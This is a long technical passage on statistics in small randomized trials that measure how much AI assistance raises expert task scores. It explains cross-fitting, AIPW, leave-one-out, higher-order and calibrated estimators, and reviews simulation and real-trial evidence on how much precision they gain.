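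Suppose heavy AI users choose the AI 80% of the time, but the assignment model estimates 70% and the outcome model predicts their scores 10 points too high. The product of the two errors is (1 − 0.8/0.7) × 10, or −1.4 points for every heavy user. This assumes that the covariates capture everything that influences both the choice and the score. If they don't, neither model can remove the additional confounding.

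Recruiting more people doesn't remove the 1.4 points unless the models also improve. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) therefore requires the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which holds if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At exactly $n^{-1/4}$, halving the error takes 16 times as many people. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches that rate when the outcome can depend on many covariates in any way.

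In a randomized trial, randomization sets the probability, so $\hat m$ equals $m$ and the product is zero even if the outcome model is poor. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* mentions this case and requires only that the outcome model converge to the truth, a condition that Van Lancker and colleagues drop.

Analysts of uplift trials should therefore not use a machine-learning model to estimate each participant's probability of being assigned the AI. Doing so would replace a known probability with an estimate and could bring back the product of errors. Van Lancker and colleagues do allow a simple logistic regression of assignment on covariates chosen in advance, which can improve precision when the outcome model is wrong.

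### What Wager and colleagues prove

*Validity* does not depend on good predictions, but precision does, and *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* gives an exact formula for the connection. The first version assumes a linear model and normally distributed data. Once the slopes have been fitted, the squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\Big(\frac{1}{n_{\text{AI}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{control}}}\Big)(\sigma^2+E),$$

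where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the covariates cannot explain and $E$ is the extra squared error, on new people, from using estimated slopes instead of the true ones. With equal arms, $E$ refers to the average of the two arms' models, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

If a pre-test explains 36% of the variance in the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 256. With perfect slopes, the standard error is 3.2 points. If errors in the slopes add 64 to the squared prediction error, the standard error rises to 3.6. If they add 144, it rises to 4, the same as for the difference in means.

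Analysts can therefore use cross-validated prediction error to choose between a lasso and a random forest, or to set a penalty. This would be unsafe in an observational study, where a model can predict outcomes well and still give a badly biased effect estimate. If $E$ shrinks to zero as the trial grows, the adjustment is "efficient", meaning that no other well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples.

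Wager and colleagues then use cross-fitting, which they call cross-estimation, to remove the normality assumption. They prove that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size when the true relationship is linear in each arm, even if the fitted slopes are inaccurate.

Wager and colleagues prove a weaker result for machine learning in general. A random forest grows each tree on a random subset of participants, so it can predict one person's score by averaging only the trees that left her out. The training sets then differ slightly between the arms. The AI-arm model uses all 50 AI-arm experts to predict a control expert's score, but only the other 49 to predict an AI-arm expert's score. This could introduce a small bias. Wager and colleagues show that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if leaving out one person barely changes the predictions, a condition they verify for random forests.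 If the predictions also converge to the truth, the estimate is efficient and the interval is valid. Predicting a whole fold at once avoids the mismatch, because everyone in the fold gets predictions from the same two models.

In their simulations with 500 covariates, cross-estimation achieved its nominal coverage, while the lasso intervals of Bloniarz and colleagues were too narrow in small samples. They also used a survey experiment in which 28,646 people were asked about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The full survey gives the effect of the wording almost exactly, so they drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 people and counted how often the 95% intervals contained that effect. Coverage was 96.3% for the difference in means, 96.5% for the cross-fitted lasso and 95.3% for the cross-fitted random forest. These samples had 20 times as many people as the running example and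 only 12 covariates.

### When an analyst can leave it out

Van Lancker and colleagues identify two situations in which a data-driven adjustment is valid without cross-fitting.

One is a linear or logistic regression refitted after the lasso or stepwise selection has chosen the covariates, provided very few covariates matter (the stricter sparsity condition from the lasso theory). A model with so few slopes cannot fit individual scores closely, and the error from using the same people twice becomes negligible in large samples. Van Lancker and colleagues suspect that the condition is stricter than necessary but haven't proved it.

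The other is a test of the strong null hypothesis that the AI changes nobody's score. The analyst fits a single model to everyone, without using data on who had the AI, and uses its prediction for both $\hat Y_{1i}$ and $\hat Y_{0i}$. Under this hypothesis, the lottery is unrelated to both the scores and the covariates. Even a model that reproduces the scores therefore contains no information about the arms, and the mean-zero argument still holds.

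The exemption applies only to the test. If the AI does work, the single model can absorb part of its effect, as when it reduced the estimate of a 6-point effect to 3 points. The test can also reject too often if the AI helps some experts and harms others so that its average effect is zero. An uplift trial needs cross-fitting or one of the simpler regressions if it reports an estimate of how much the AI helps and a confidence interval.

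Cross-fitting doesn't guarantee better results in a small trial. Van Lancker and colleagues simulated stroke trials with 200 patients, in which the correct false-positive rate was 2.5%. When stepwise selection chose from 16 candidate terms, the rate was 2.8% with cross-fitting and 3.0% with a correction for the number of terms. With three candidate terms, it was 2.9% with cross-fitting and 2.6% with the correction. With 500 patients, all of these rates were between 2.5% and 2.6%.

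*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) also finds no detectable undercoverage without cross-fitting on a standard benchmark for causal inference, although cross-fitting did raise coverage there. I would still use cross-fitting by default for random forests and other flexible models, because an analyst with a single trial cannot tell whether skipping it would be harmless. It does add some variance, because the estimate depends on how the data are randomly split into folds.

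## Which form of cross-fitting suits a trial of 50 to 200 people?

A model trained on a few dozen people often predicts badly. Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased even then, but bad predictions make it noisy. Among the versions proposed for small trials, the best performers in simulations with 40 covariates and 100 people included five-fold cross-fitting of a lasso with a refit, and a "higher-order" estimator that uses the covariates of both arms to predict the scores in each. With ten covariates or fewer, the choice between versions hardly matters.

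### What splitting costs

Five folds leave 80 of the 100 experts for training, 40 from each arm. A separate regression in each arm with 40 covariates has 41 coefficients to estimate from 40 people, so least squares no longer has a unique solution. A single ANCOVA for both arms still works, but the smaller training set makes it less precise. If all 40 covariates are useless, training on 80 people instead of 99 raises the standard error of the cross-fitted estimate from 5.3 points to 5.8.

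The estimate also depends on the random split, so two analysts with the same data and plan but different random seeds will get different answers. Suppose each expert's two predictions, with and without AI, both differ by about 8 points, in the same direction, from what the models would predict after training on a huge trial. That typically moves the estimate by about 1.6 points, and part of that shift changes with the split.

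Cross-fitting can add a slight bias when the lottery fixes the size of each arm. Suppose a trial has 100 experts, 50 in each arm, and an analyst predicts each expert's score as the average of the other 99, then compares the arms on actual minus predicted scores. Those 99 include 49 people who had the AI if the expert is in the AI arm, but 50 if the expert is in the control arm. The predictions are therefore a little too low in the AI arm, and the adjusted difference is always 100/99 of the difference in means, so a 6-point effect comes out as 6.06 points on average.

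### Splitting each arm separately

The usual theory of cross-fitting treats participants as independent draws from a large population, so one fold's data carry no information about another's. Fixing the arm sizes makes the assignments in different folds dependent. For example, if 50 of 100 people are given the AI and 13 of them are in a fold of 20, the other 80 people must include the remaining 37.

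Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional cross-fitting for unbiased machine-learning-assisted covariate adjustment in randomized experiments*, treat the participants as fixed and random assignment as the only source of chance. Their remedy is to split participants into folds by a method that matches how the trial assigned them to arms. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) describes the construction for two folds. If the trial assigned participants by coin flips, the analyst can assign them to folds by further independent coin flips. If the trial fixed the arm sizes, the analyst randomly splits each arm into groups of prescribed sizes, then combines one group from each arm to form each fold.

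Each fold is then its own small lottery, like the folds of ten and ten in the running example, and the model's errors average out as they do under coin flips. If the share of people who had the AI differs between folds, the analyst has to use each fold's own share as $\pi$. Lu and colleagues use this method with machine-learning models to get unbiased estimates and valid inference, even when the models are wrong, and they also cover stratified trials. The method has no drawbacks, so any trial that uses folds should adopt it.

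### Repeating the split

An analyst can make the estimate depend less on the split by cross-fitting many times with different splits and combining the results. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, calls this repeated cross-fitting and develops a central limit theorem for these estimators, which justifies a normal confidence interval.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* suggests taking either the mean or the median of the estimates from the different splits. The median is less sensitive to a single split whose model gives an extreme estimate. To get the median's standard error, the analyst squares each split's standard error, adds the squared distance between that split's estimate and the median, and takes the square root of the median of these sums. Suppose five splits give effects of 3.9, 4.6, 5.0, 5.2 and 6.3 points, each with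 a standard error of 3.3. The combined estimate is 5.0, and its standard error is still 3.3 after rounding, because the estimates vary across splits by much less than the sampling error.

Repeating cross-fitting with different splits removes only the noise from the split. Each split uses 80 of the same 100 people for training, so a model that overfits in one split will usually overfit in all of them. The analysis plan should fix the number of splits and the seed so that an analyst can't pick a favourable result.

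### Leaving out one person at a time

Leave-one-out cross-fitting uses the largest possible training set, leaving out only the person whose score the model predicts. It needs no random split, so two analysts using linear regression will get the same answer.

Edward Wu and Johann Gagnon-Bartsch developed a version that works with any prediction model. Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues (2023), in *Precise unbiased estimation in randomized experiments using auxiliary observational data*, explain it through a single number for each participant,

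$$m_i=\pi Y_i(0)+(1-\pi)Y_i(1),$$

which for equal chances is halfway between her two potential scores. An expert who would score 62 with AI and 55 without has $m_i=58.5$. If she is in the AI arm, twice the distance from 58.5 to her score is 7 points, which is exactly her effect. If she is in the control arm, the same calculation with the sign reversed also gives 7.

Nobody knows $m_i$, so the analyst predicts it from everyone else's data. Suppose the models predict 60 with AI and 51 without, for a midpoint of 55.5. Her estimated effect is then 2 × (62 − 55.5) = 13 if she had the AI and −2 × (55 − 55.5) = 1 if she didn't. Each is wrong by 6 points, but they are equally likely and their average is 7. The result is the AIPW estimate in another form. With equal chances, the standard error is approximately

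$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{E_{\text{AI}}+E_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $E$ is an arm's typical leave-one-out error (the root of the mean squared error). Errors of 16 points in both arms give 3.2 points.

The proof assumes a separate coin flip for each participant, so a trial with fixed arm sizes needs a modified algorithm. Conditional cross-fitting doesn't help here because a fold of one person can't contain both arms.

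Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also train models on people outside the trial. They analysed 33 experiments on a homework platform. Each experiment typically has a few hundred students, while the platform's database holds hundreds of thousands of others. They add the outside model's prediction as one more covariate, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the outsiders differ from the participants. An uplift team that has already given the same task to other people could do this too, replacing 40 covariates with one without using any of the trial's data to train the model.

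### Linear regression with many covariates

When each arm has its own linear regression, Chiang and colleagues replace each participant's own-arm prediction with a leave-one-out prediction. Dividing each residual by one minus the participant's leverage gives the leave-one-out errors without refitting the regression for each participant.

This removes the main bias term entirely. If leverage is spread evenly, their theorem implies that the remaining error is negligible as long as $p$ grows more slowly than about $n^{3/4}$. Two parts of that error have to vanish: one of order $p^{5/2}/n^2$, which allows $p$ to grow almost as fast as $n^{4/5}$, and one of order $p^4/n^3$, up to logarithms, which sets the stricter limit of $n^{3/4}$. For 100 people, $n^{3/4}$ is about 32, compared with 22 for Lei and Ding's correction and 10 for the uncorrected regression, though these figures illustrate growth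 rates and are not cut-offs.

In simulations with 500 people, a fifth of them treated, and up to 75 covariates with extreme values, the leave-one-out estimate had the least bias when the outcomes were constructed to maximize it. With normally distributed errors and 30 or more covariates, the estimate that used a formula to remove the bias exactly had a standard deviation over ten times that of the others.

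Removing bias does not make 40 slopes per arm a good idea. Matsushita and Otsu show that the error of the leave-one-out estimate first falls and then rises as covariates are added. They choose the set of covariates that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i\in t}e_i^2+\frac{2\hat\sigma^2k}{n_t},$$

where $k$ is the number of covariates in the set and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual from a regression on all the candidates. In an arm of 50, a useless covariate lowers the first term by about 2% of the unexplained variance through luck, and the penalty should charge 4% for it. But a regression on 40 candidates leaves residuals so small that $\hat\sigma^2$ is only about 18% of its proper size. The charge drops to 0.7%, and the rule will tend to keep useless covariates. It suits trials that have far fewer candidates than people in each arm.

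### Ridge regression for unusual participants

Leave-one-out predictions are least accurate for people with unusual covariates. An expert with a leverage of 0.95 has a leave-one-out error 20 times her residual, and a few such people can dominate the estimate. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2025) limits their influence with a ridge penalty.

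With equal arms, the method is equivalent to a single regression of scores on covariates across both arms, so it estimates 40 slopes from 99 people rather than the 49 available to a separate regression in each arm. If the penalty is $c$ times the largest sum of squared covariate values for any participant, no one's leverage can exceed $1/(1+c)$. Setting $c=1$ caps leverage at 0.5, so each leave-one-out error is at most twice the size of the corresponding residual. This rule uses only the covariates, whereas tuning the penalty on everyone's scores would break the separation the proof depends on.

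The penalty also shrinks useful slopes. With 40 uncorrelated, normally distributed covariates and 100 experts, setting $c=1$ would roughly halve them. Halving the slope on a good pre-test still keeps three-quarters of its variance reduction, so the loss is moderate.

Abadie and colleagues prove that the estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, whether people are assigned by coin flips or the arm sizes are fixed in advance. For fixed arm sizes, they rescale the scores used to train the regression. In a trial with 50 experts per arm, when the regression leaves out an expert from the AI arm, they multiply the other AI-arm scores by about 1.01 and the control scores by 0.99, so that both arms have equal weight again. In the example where a 6-point effect came out as 6.06, this brings the estimate back to 6. They tested the method on two experiments in which the same people experienced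 both conditions, which gives a realistic true effect to compare with, and found coverage close to the nominal level. Their large-sample theory assumes that the number of covariates stays fixed as the sample grows.

### Higher-order estimators

A regression on the AI arm alone ignores what the control experts' covariates reveal about how the covariates are related. Higher-order estimators use that information. Their prediction of expert $i$'s score with AI is a weighted sum of the other AI-arm scores:

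$$\hat Y_{1i}=\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}\frac{T_j}{\pi}Y_j.$$

The weight $H_{ij}$ measures how similar the covariates of experts $i$ and $j$ are, and the analyst computes it from the covariates of all 100 people. Leaving out the term $j=i$ removes expert $i$'s own score, whose weight $H_{ii}$ would be her leverage.

Alene and colleagues show that leaving it out cuts the bias by a factor of $n$. In the running example, if leverage is unrelated to the scores, the bias falls from about 2.4 points to 0.02. The remaining bias can matter when the arms are unequal. With 20 of the 100 experts in the AI arm, it would be about 0.9 points.

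A centred version subtracts a leverage-weighted average of the arm's scores before applying the weights, which removes the remaining bias and prevents a large loss of precision. Alene and colleagues simulated blood pressure, whose values are all far from zero. With about 50 covariates, the standard deviation was 5.2 for the uncentred estimate and 2.2 for the centred one, compared with 3.1 without adjustment. Test scores that average 55 are also far from zero, so an uplift trial should use the centred version.

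When the outcome is success or failure, a related jackknife estimator uses leave-one-out logistic predictions instead of linear ones. Its theory holds even when the number of covariates grows almost as fast as $n^{2/3}$.

### The calibration step

Cross-fitted predictions can be so noisy that adjusting for them makes the estimate less precise. Cohen and Fogarty proposed a final regression, called calibration, to prevent this. In each arm, the analyst regresses the actual scores on both cross-fitted predictions, the score with AI and the score without it, and uses the fitted equation to produce new predictions for everyone. If the original predictions are useless, their slopes are near zero and the estimate is roughly the difference in means. In the example with 40 useless covariates, calibration would reduce the standard error from 5.8 points to about 4.

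The guarantee against harm holds in large samples. The calibration step estimates three coefficients per arm from the same people whose scores it adjusts, which brings back a little own-observation bias. Still, *Data-Adaptive and Model-Robust Covariate Adjustment for Time-to-Event Outcomes in Stratified Randomized Trials* reports that the AIPW estimator had better coverage with calibration than without it in small simulated samples.

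Calibration can fail badly after leave-one-out fitting. Suppose a lasso selects no covariates, so it predicts each AI-arm expert's score as the average of the other 49. That average falls linearly as her own score rises, so the calibration regression would reproduce every score and leave residuals of zero. With five folds, everyone from the same arm and fold gets the same prediction, so the regression can't reproduce every score this way. Five folds are safer than leave-one-out fitting when the model might select no covariates.

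### A direct comparison

Alene and colleagues compared most of these methods in September 2026. They simulated trials of 50, 100 and 200 people, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The number of covariates ranged from 5% to 70% of the number of people. A coin flip assigned each person to an arm, and the treatment effect was the same for everyone. In the main setting, every covariate was at least weakly related to the outcome, and together they explained two-thirds of its variance within the arms. Cross-fitting used five folds.

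The table shows the results for 100 people and 40 covariates, rescaled so that the average unadjusted standard error is 4 points. On that scale the true effect is 6.2 points. With 1,000 runs, measured coverage can differ from a true 95% by about 1.4 percentage points through chance alone.

| Method | Actual standard error | Average reported standard error | Coverage | Trials that detect the effect |
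|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 | 4.0 | 95.4% | 34.8% |
| Plain regression | 2.9 | 1.8 | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Post-lasso | 3.0 | 1.8 | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Cross-fitted regression | 3.0 | 3.4 | 97.2% | 43.5% |
| Cross-fitted post-lasso | 2.9 | 3.4 | 96.8% | 44.7% |
| Higher-order, uncentred | 2.9 | 3.0 | 96.3% | 53.9% |
| Higher-order, centred | 2.9 | 3.0 | 95.5% | 55.0% |
| Jackknife | 3.0 | 3.0 | 94.6% | 55.1% |
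| Jackknife, calibrated | 2.9 | 2.9 | 94.0% | 57.4% |

All the adjusted estimates are about equally precise. They differ in whether their reported standard errors are right. Plain regression and post-lasso detect the effect most often, but only because their confidence intervals are too narrow.

The cross-fitted regressions err in the other direction, probably because the simulation calculates their estimates and standard errors differently. The estimates average the predicted effects without the residual correction, while the standard errors come from the AIPW contributions, which include it. An analyst who uses the AIPW formula for both should expect an actual standard error close to 3.4 points, which is still below 4.

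With 70 covariates, cross-fitted regression without selection was less precise than no adjustment. Each model estimated 72 coefficients from 80 people. On a scale where the unadjusted standard error is again 4 points, the method's actual standard error was 5.2 points and its average reported standard error was 7.6. It detected the effect in 4.1% of trials, compared with 27.2% without adjustment. Cross-fitted post-lasso and the centred higher-order estimate were still more precise than no adjustment, with actual standard errors of about 3.4 and 3.5 points.

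Plain regression's coverage barely improved in larger trials when the number of covariates grew in proportion to the number of people. With 40 covariates per 100 people, its coverage was 71.1% for 50 people and 73.3% for 200, compared with 93.6% and 95.0% for the centred higher-order estimate. With five covariates for 100 people, plain regression's coverage was 93.7%.

In trials of 200 people where only five of 80 covariates mattered, selecting covariates with cross-fitted post-lasso cut the actual standard error by 37%, compared with 27% for the centred higher-order estimate. Without cross-fitting, post-lasso's confidence intervals contained the true effect only 85.9% of the time, partly because the lasso kept more than the five relevant covariates. An uplift trial with one strong pre-test and a long questionnaire probably resembles this setting more than the main one.

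The third setting used real covariates from the sleep-apnea trial, with 124 patients per simulated trial. Cross-fitted post-lasso and the centred higher-order estimate again did well, with coverage between 94% and 98% throughout. The calibrated jackknife had only 82.1% coverage with six covariates, and with 67 covariates it was no more precise than the unadjusted estimate. Alene and colleagues still list it among the reliable methods, which these figures don't support.

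In their reanalysis of the actual trial, the unadjusted interval for blood pressure was 8.9 mmHg wide. With 50 covariates, cross-fitted regression widened it to 13.4, while cross-fitted post-lasso and the centred higher-order estimate narrowed it to 7.4 and 7.3. With the best six covariates, cross-fitted post-lasso gave an interval of 6.0. But the researchers picked those six using all 124 patients' outcomes before splitting the data, so the cross-fitting could not account for the selection.

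Plain regression with HC1 standard errors, a much simpler method, matched the coverage of the best methods in the main setting. With 40 covariates and 100 people, its intervals were within 1% of the width of the centred higher-order intervals. For post-lasso, HC1 raised coverage from 77.4% to 94.6% and HC3 raised it to 99.1%, but the degrees-of-freedom factor raised it only to 87.1%. The appendix reports these corrections only for the setting in which every covariate matters. That is a weak test for post-lasso, because selection is most dangerous when the lasso has many useless covariates to choose from.

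### Success or failure in very small trials

Cross-fitting worked less well when the outcome was success or failure. In trials of 50 people, where the number of covariates was 5% to 40% of the number of people, the intervals from cross-fitted Bayesian logistic regression contained the true effect only 88.6% to 92.2% of the time, and selecting covariates with the lasso didn't help. Alene and colleagues suspect the cause is the small regression that shifts the predictions to match each arm's success rate, which is hard to estimate from so few people. Coverage was generally better with 200 people, but with 80 covariates it was still only 92.7%, or 91.7% with the lasso.

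The centred higher-order estimate, which uses linear predictions even for these outcomes, had coverage of 92.0% to 96.5% in the same trials of 50. But it improved precision only slightly. With 100 people and 40 covariates, it detected the effect in 24.7% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the raw difference in success rates. With five covariates, the figures were 31.1% and 25.4%.

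## How much precision does adjustment gain in practice?

Anyone simulating covariate adjustment has to assume how well the covariates predict the outcome. In their main setting, Alene and colleagues assumed that the covariates explained two-thirds of the variance within the arms, and few questionnaires predict outcomes nearly that well. In real health trials, adjustment typically removes about a tenth of the variance of the estimate. In online experiments with long records of each person's past behaviour, it can remove more than two-thirds. This difference comes mostly from the quality of the covariates and has little to do with the choice between regression and machine learning.

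### Fifty health trials

*How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 50 trials with public data. The trials had 29,094 participants in total, more than half of them in three large trials. The median trial had 137 participants, not far from the size of a typical uplift trial. Many trials had several outcomes or more than two arms, which gave 574 comparisons, 445 on continuous outcomes and 129 on binary ones.

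For each comparison, the researchers calculated the difference in means and adjusted estimates. Their regression methods included ANCOVA, the interacted regression and G-computation with logistic regression. Their machine-learning methods were targeted maximum likelihood and double machine learning, which in a randomized trial is the cross-fitted AIPW estimator. Both machine-learning methods used an ensemble of ordinary regression, elastic net, a random forest and a related tree-based method. The researchers ran each method once with all the available covariates, once with the three most strongly correlated with the outcome, and once with a standard list of age, sex, weight, the baseline value of the outcome and any factors used to stratify the randomization.

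Across all methods, the median reduction in variance was 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for binary ones. In the running example, a 13.3% reduction lowers the standard error from 4 points to 3.7 and raises the chance of detecting an 8-point effect from about 50% to 57%. A 4.6% reduction lowers the standard error only to 3.9. For binary outcomes, ANCOVA with the standard list did better, with a median reduction of 10.6%. The adjusted estimates fell above and below the unadjusted ones about equally often, so adjustment did not consistently shift results in either direction.

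Machine learning adjustment was no more precise than simple regression (ANCOVA). It came close in large trials and was generally less precise in small ones. The researchers also tried nine algorithms one at a time with targeted maximum likelihood. In the median comparison, elastic net, the random forest and the other tree method reduced the variance, while the remaining six algorithms increased it.

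Double machine learning also failed to run in 12% of the binary analyses when it used all covariates or the top three, and in 8% with the standard list. Targeted maximum likelihood failed in 3% to 4%, and ANCOVA never did. Most failures involved rare outcomes. If only two of the 50 control experts in an uplift trial succeed, and the controls are split into five folds of ten, there is an 18% chance that both successes land in the same fold. When the analyst sets that fold aside, the control arm's training data contain no successes, so a logistic regression cannot estimate how the covariates relate to success.

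### Estimated precision and actual precision

ANCOVA with all covariates had the largest gains for continuous outcomes, and they were especially large in small trials. This looks suspicious because theory and simulation both predict the opposite, since a small trial has the least data for estimating many slopes.

The supplement explains how this could happen. It defines the gain in precision as

$$1-\frac{\hat V_{\text{adjusted}}}{\hat V_{\text{unadjusted}}},$$

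where each $\hat V$ is the variance that the method itself estimates. Nobody can repeat a real trial thousands of times to see how much its estimate varies, so a comparison of this kind has to rely on estimated variances. But the robust formula in the supplement has no correction for the number of coefficients, and an overfitted regression leaves residuals that are too small.

In the example with 40 useless covariates and 100 experts, ANCOVA raises the true standard error from 4 points to 5.2, which increases the variance by 69%. The estimated standard errors can hide this loss. The usual large-sample formula gives 3.1 points, which would count as a 40% reduction in variance. The robust formula that allows for noise in the slopes gives about 4.0 points if the analyst leaves out the HC1 factor, which would count as no change.

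Some of the 50 trials had even more covariates per person than the running example. A trial of cognitive training had 38 children and 21 covariates, and a trial of supermarket discounts had 64 people in three arms and 38 covariates. With 38 people in two arms, 21 columns of random numbers would account for 58% of the variance within the arms by chance, on average.

Shao and colleagues counted how often adjustment changed whether a comparison was statistically significant. For continuous outcomes, the table shows the share of non-significant comparisons that became significant after adjustment ("gained") and the share of significant comparisons that became non-significant ("lost").

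| Method | All covariates: gained / lost | Top three: gained / lost | Standard list: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOVA | 17% / 4% | 6% / 2% | 6% / 2% |
| Interacted regression | 12% / 7% | 7% / 2% | 6% / 2% |
| Double machine learning | 7% / 4% | 6% / 3% | 6% / 4% |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 5% / 3% | 5% / 2% | 5% / 2% |

Giving ANCOVA all the covariates nearly triples its rate of new significant results, while the rate for double machine learning barely changes. If the extra covariates were that informative, a cross-fitted ensemble that includes linear regression and elastic net should have picked up some of that information. Overfitting explains the pattern better, since it narrows ANCOVA's intervals whether or not the covariates are useful. Part of ANCOVA's advantage may still be real, because cross-fitting trains each model on fewer people.

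The supplement also reports an AIPW estimator that uses ordinary regression models and a different software package. It lost precision in small trials when it adjusted for all covariates. Shao and colleagues suspect that this package's variance estimates are conservative when there are nearly as many covariates as people. If they are right, the choice of variance formula can determine whether adjustment appears to improve or reduce precision.

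Choosing the top three covariates has a milder version of the same problem, because the researchers used everyone's outcomes to choose them. The standard list avoids this problem, and its gains were smaller but consistently positive. In medium and large trials, the choice of method made little difference when the standard list was used. The evidence supports the paper's main recommendation to use ANCOVA with a few predictive covariates named in advance. It does not establish that a small trial gains precision by adding every covariate it has.

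The same flaw makes the comparison between regression and machine learning unfair when both use all covariates, because cross-fitted residuals don't shrink in this way. The comparison is fairer with the standard list of covariates, and machine learning still had no visible advantage there.

### Where machine learning helped more

Guo and colleagues developed MLRATE, which makes cross-fitted predictions and then uses them as a control variable in a linear regression, as Meta's *Improving experiment precision with machine learning* (2021) explains. They tested it on 48 outcomes that Facebook routinely monitors, using experiments in which both arms received the same product. MLRATE's estimates had over 70% lower variance than the difference in means.

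Most of that reduction came from adjusting for one covariate, the same outcome measured before the experiment. MLRATE's variance was about 19% lower than that of a regression that adjusted only for this covariate. If MLRATE leaves 30% of the original variance, the simple regression leaves roughly 0.30/0.81, or 37%. The single covariate therefore removed about 63% of the variance, and machine learning removed another 7 percentage points.

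List and colleagues found smaller advantages in four field experiments. The table shows how many fewer participants an experiment would need for the same precision with machine learning instead of linear adjustment.

| Experiment | Outcome | Participants saved by machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft, a ride-hailing company | cancelled rides | almost none |
| Oregon health insurance lottery | emergency room visits | 5–6% |
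| Water conservation messages | water use | 6% |
| Same, with logarithm of the outcome only | log water use | 24% |
| Same, with logarithms of outcome and covariates | log water use | 4% |
| CogX, a preschool programme | cognitive test scores | 8% |

The 24% figure is a special case. Water use after the messages depends on water use before them, but a straight line fits this relationship badly if an analyst takes logarithms of only the later measurement. Machine learning can learn the curve, but a linear regression gives nearly all of the same benefit if the analyst also takes logarithms of the covariates. Machine learning therefore protects against a badly specified regression, which has some value when nobody knows beforehand how a covariate relates to the outcome.

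At Lyft, covariate adjustment made an effect on cancellations considerably easier to detect. The flexible model improved little on the linear one, and it predicted the number of cancelled rides slightly worse.

### Sample size and signal

A flexible model improves on a linear one when the curves and interactions it finds reduce the variance by more than its estimation errors add. Suppose a linear function of the pre-test explains 36% of the variance in the running example, which leaves 256 of the original 400 squared points. Curves and interactions could explain another 20. With unlimited training data, machine learning would leave 236, which is 8% less than linear adjustment leaves. With only 40 people per arm to train on, the model's errors might add 60, for a total of 296. The standard error would then be 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 for linear adjustment.

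Learning error shrinks as a trial grows. List and colleagues found evidence of this in Lyft's passenger records, which they divided into thousands of placebo experiments of different sizes. Flexible adjustment removed a larger share of the variance in the larger experiments. The cross-fitted intervals had excellent coverage even with only hundreds of passengers, so the main drawback of a small sample was lower precision.

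When the researchers skipped cross-fitting and the treatment had a real effect, the estimate was on average 1.33 standard errors too close to zero. In experiments ten times as large, the bias was still 1.16 standard errors.

But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because machine learning only matched regression in Shao and colleagues' trials with more than 500 people. The relationship between the covariates and the outcome also has to be curved for machine learning to do better. In a simulation with 1,000 people by List and colleagues, machine learning was slightly less precise than linear adjustment when the true relationship was a straight line, but it became the more precise method as the curvature increased.

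The total gain from adjustment depends more on how well the covariates predict the outcome than on the choice of estimator. Facebook can predict how much someone will use a feature from that person's past use, whereas age, sex and weight are much weaker predictors of whether a patient will recover. An uplift trial with a long questionnaire and no pre-test probably resembles the health trials, and a good pre-test brings it somewhat closer to Facebook's situation. List and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that researchers who want more power should look for better covariates before better estimators.

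In simulated trials of 30 to 150 people, the cross-fitted $R^2$ reliably predicted the reduction in variance, though it tended to be slightly low. A team with pilot data can compute this $R^2$ for a linear model and a flexible one, choose the model with the higher value before the trial begins, and multiply the planned sample size by $1-R^2$.

### Borrowing a model from outside the trial

A trial of 100 people is too small to train a good flexible model, but it can use one trained on other data. Suppose a team gave the same task to 2,000 people last year and fitted a random forest to their scores. The forest turns each expert's 40 covariates into one predicted score, so ANCOVA estimates one slope instead of 40. If the predicted scores correlate at 0.6 with the actual ones within each arm, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, the same as with an equally predictive pre-test.

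This prediction needs no cross-fitting. The forest was not trained on the trial's outcomes, so its prediction for an expert is the same whichever arm she is in. For this reason, Guo and colleagues treat predictions from a model trained only on pre-experiment data as an ordinary covariate.

As Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues explain, analysts may build, test and rebuild the model as often as they like on data from people outside the trial. They may not use the trial's outcomes to choose between versions of the model or to decide whether to use its predictions at all. An analyst who tries five models and keeps the one that best predicts the trial's scores has fitted a model to those scores, which brings back own-observation bias.

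Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues analysed 33 experiments that compared ways of teaching mathematics on a homework platform, such as text hints and video hints. The outcome was whether a student completed the assignment. The researchers trained a neural network on records from 141,039 students outside the experiments to predict completion from up to ten earlier assignments.

They first subtracted each student's prediction from the outcome and compared the arms, which fixes the slope at 1, like analysing improvement over a pre-test. Precision improved in 27 of the 33 experiments, but in one the network predicted so badly that the loss of precision was equivalent to discarding about 45% of the students. When they instead used the prediction as a covariate, with a slope estimated from the other participants, precision was about as good as that of the difference in means or better in every experiment.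 Plain ANCOVA with the prediction as its only covariate did about equally well.

Combining the outside prediction with nine ordinary covariates gave the best results. The gain over the difference in means was equivalent to adding more than 10% to the sample in 28 experiments, and more than 25% in 15. The largest gain was equivalent to 175% more students, but that experiment had only 26 students, 15 in one arm and 11 in the other, so its estimated variances are too uncertain to take the figure literally.

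The outside model accounts for only part of the gain in precision. Compared with a random forest that used only the nine ordinary covariates, adding the model's prediction was equivalent to increasing the sample by more than 10% in only six experiments. Which trials will benefit is also hard to predict. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tried to judge this from how closely the participants resembled the outsiders, and concluded that their measure didn't work.

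### Predictions from a language model

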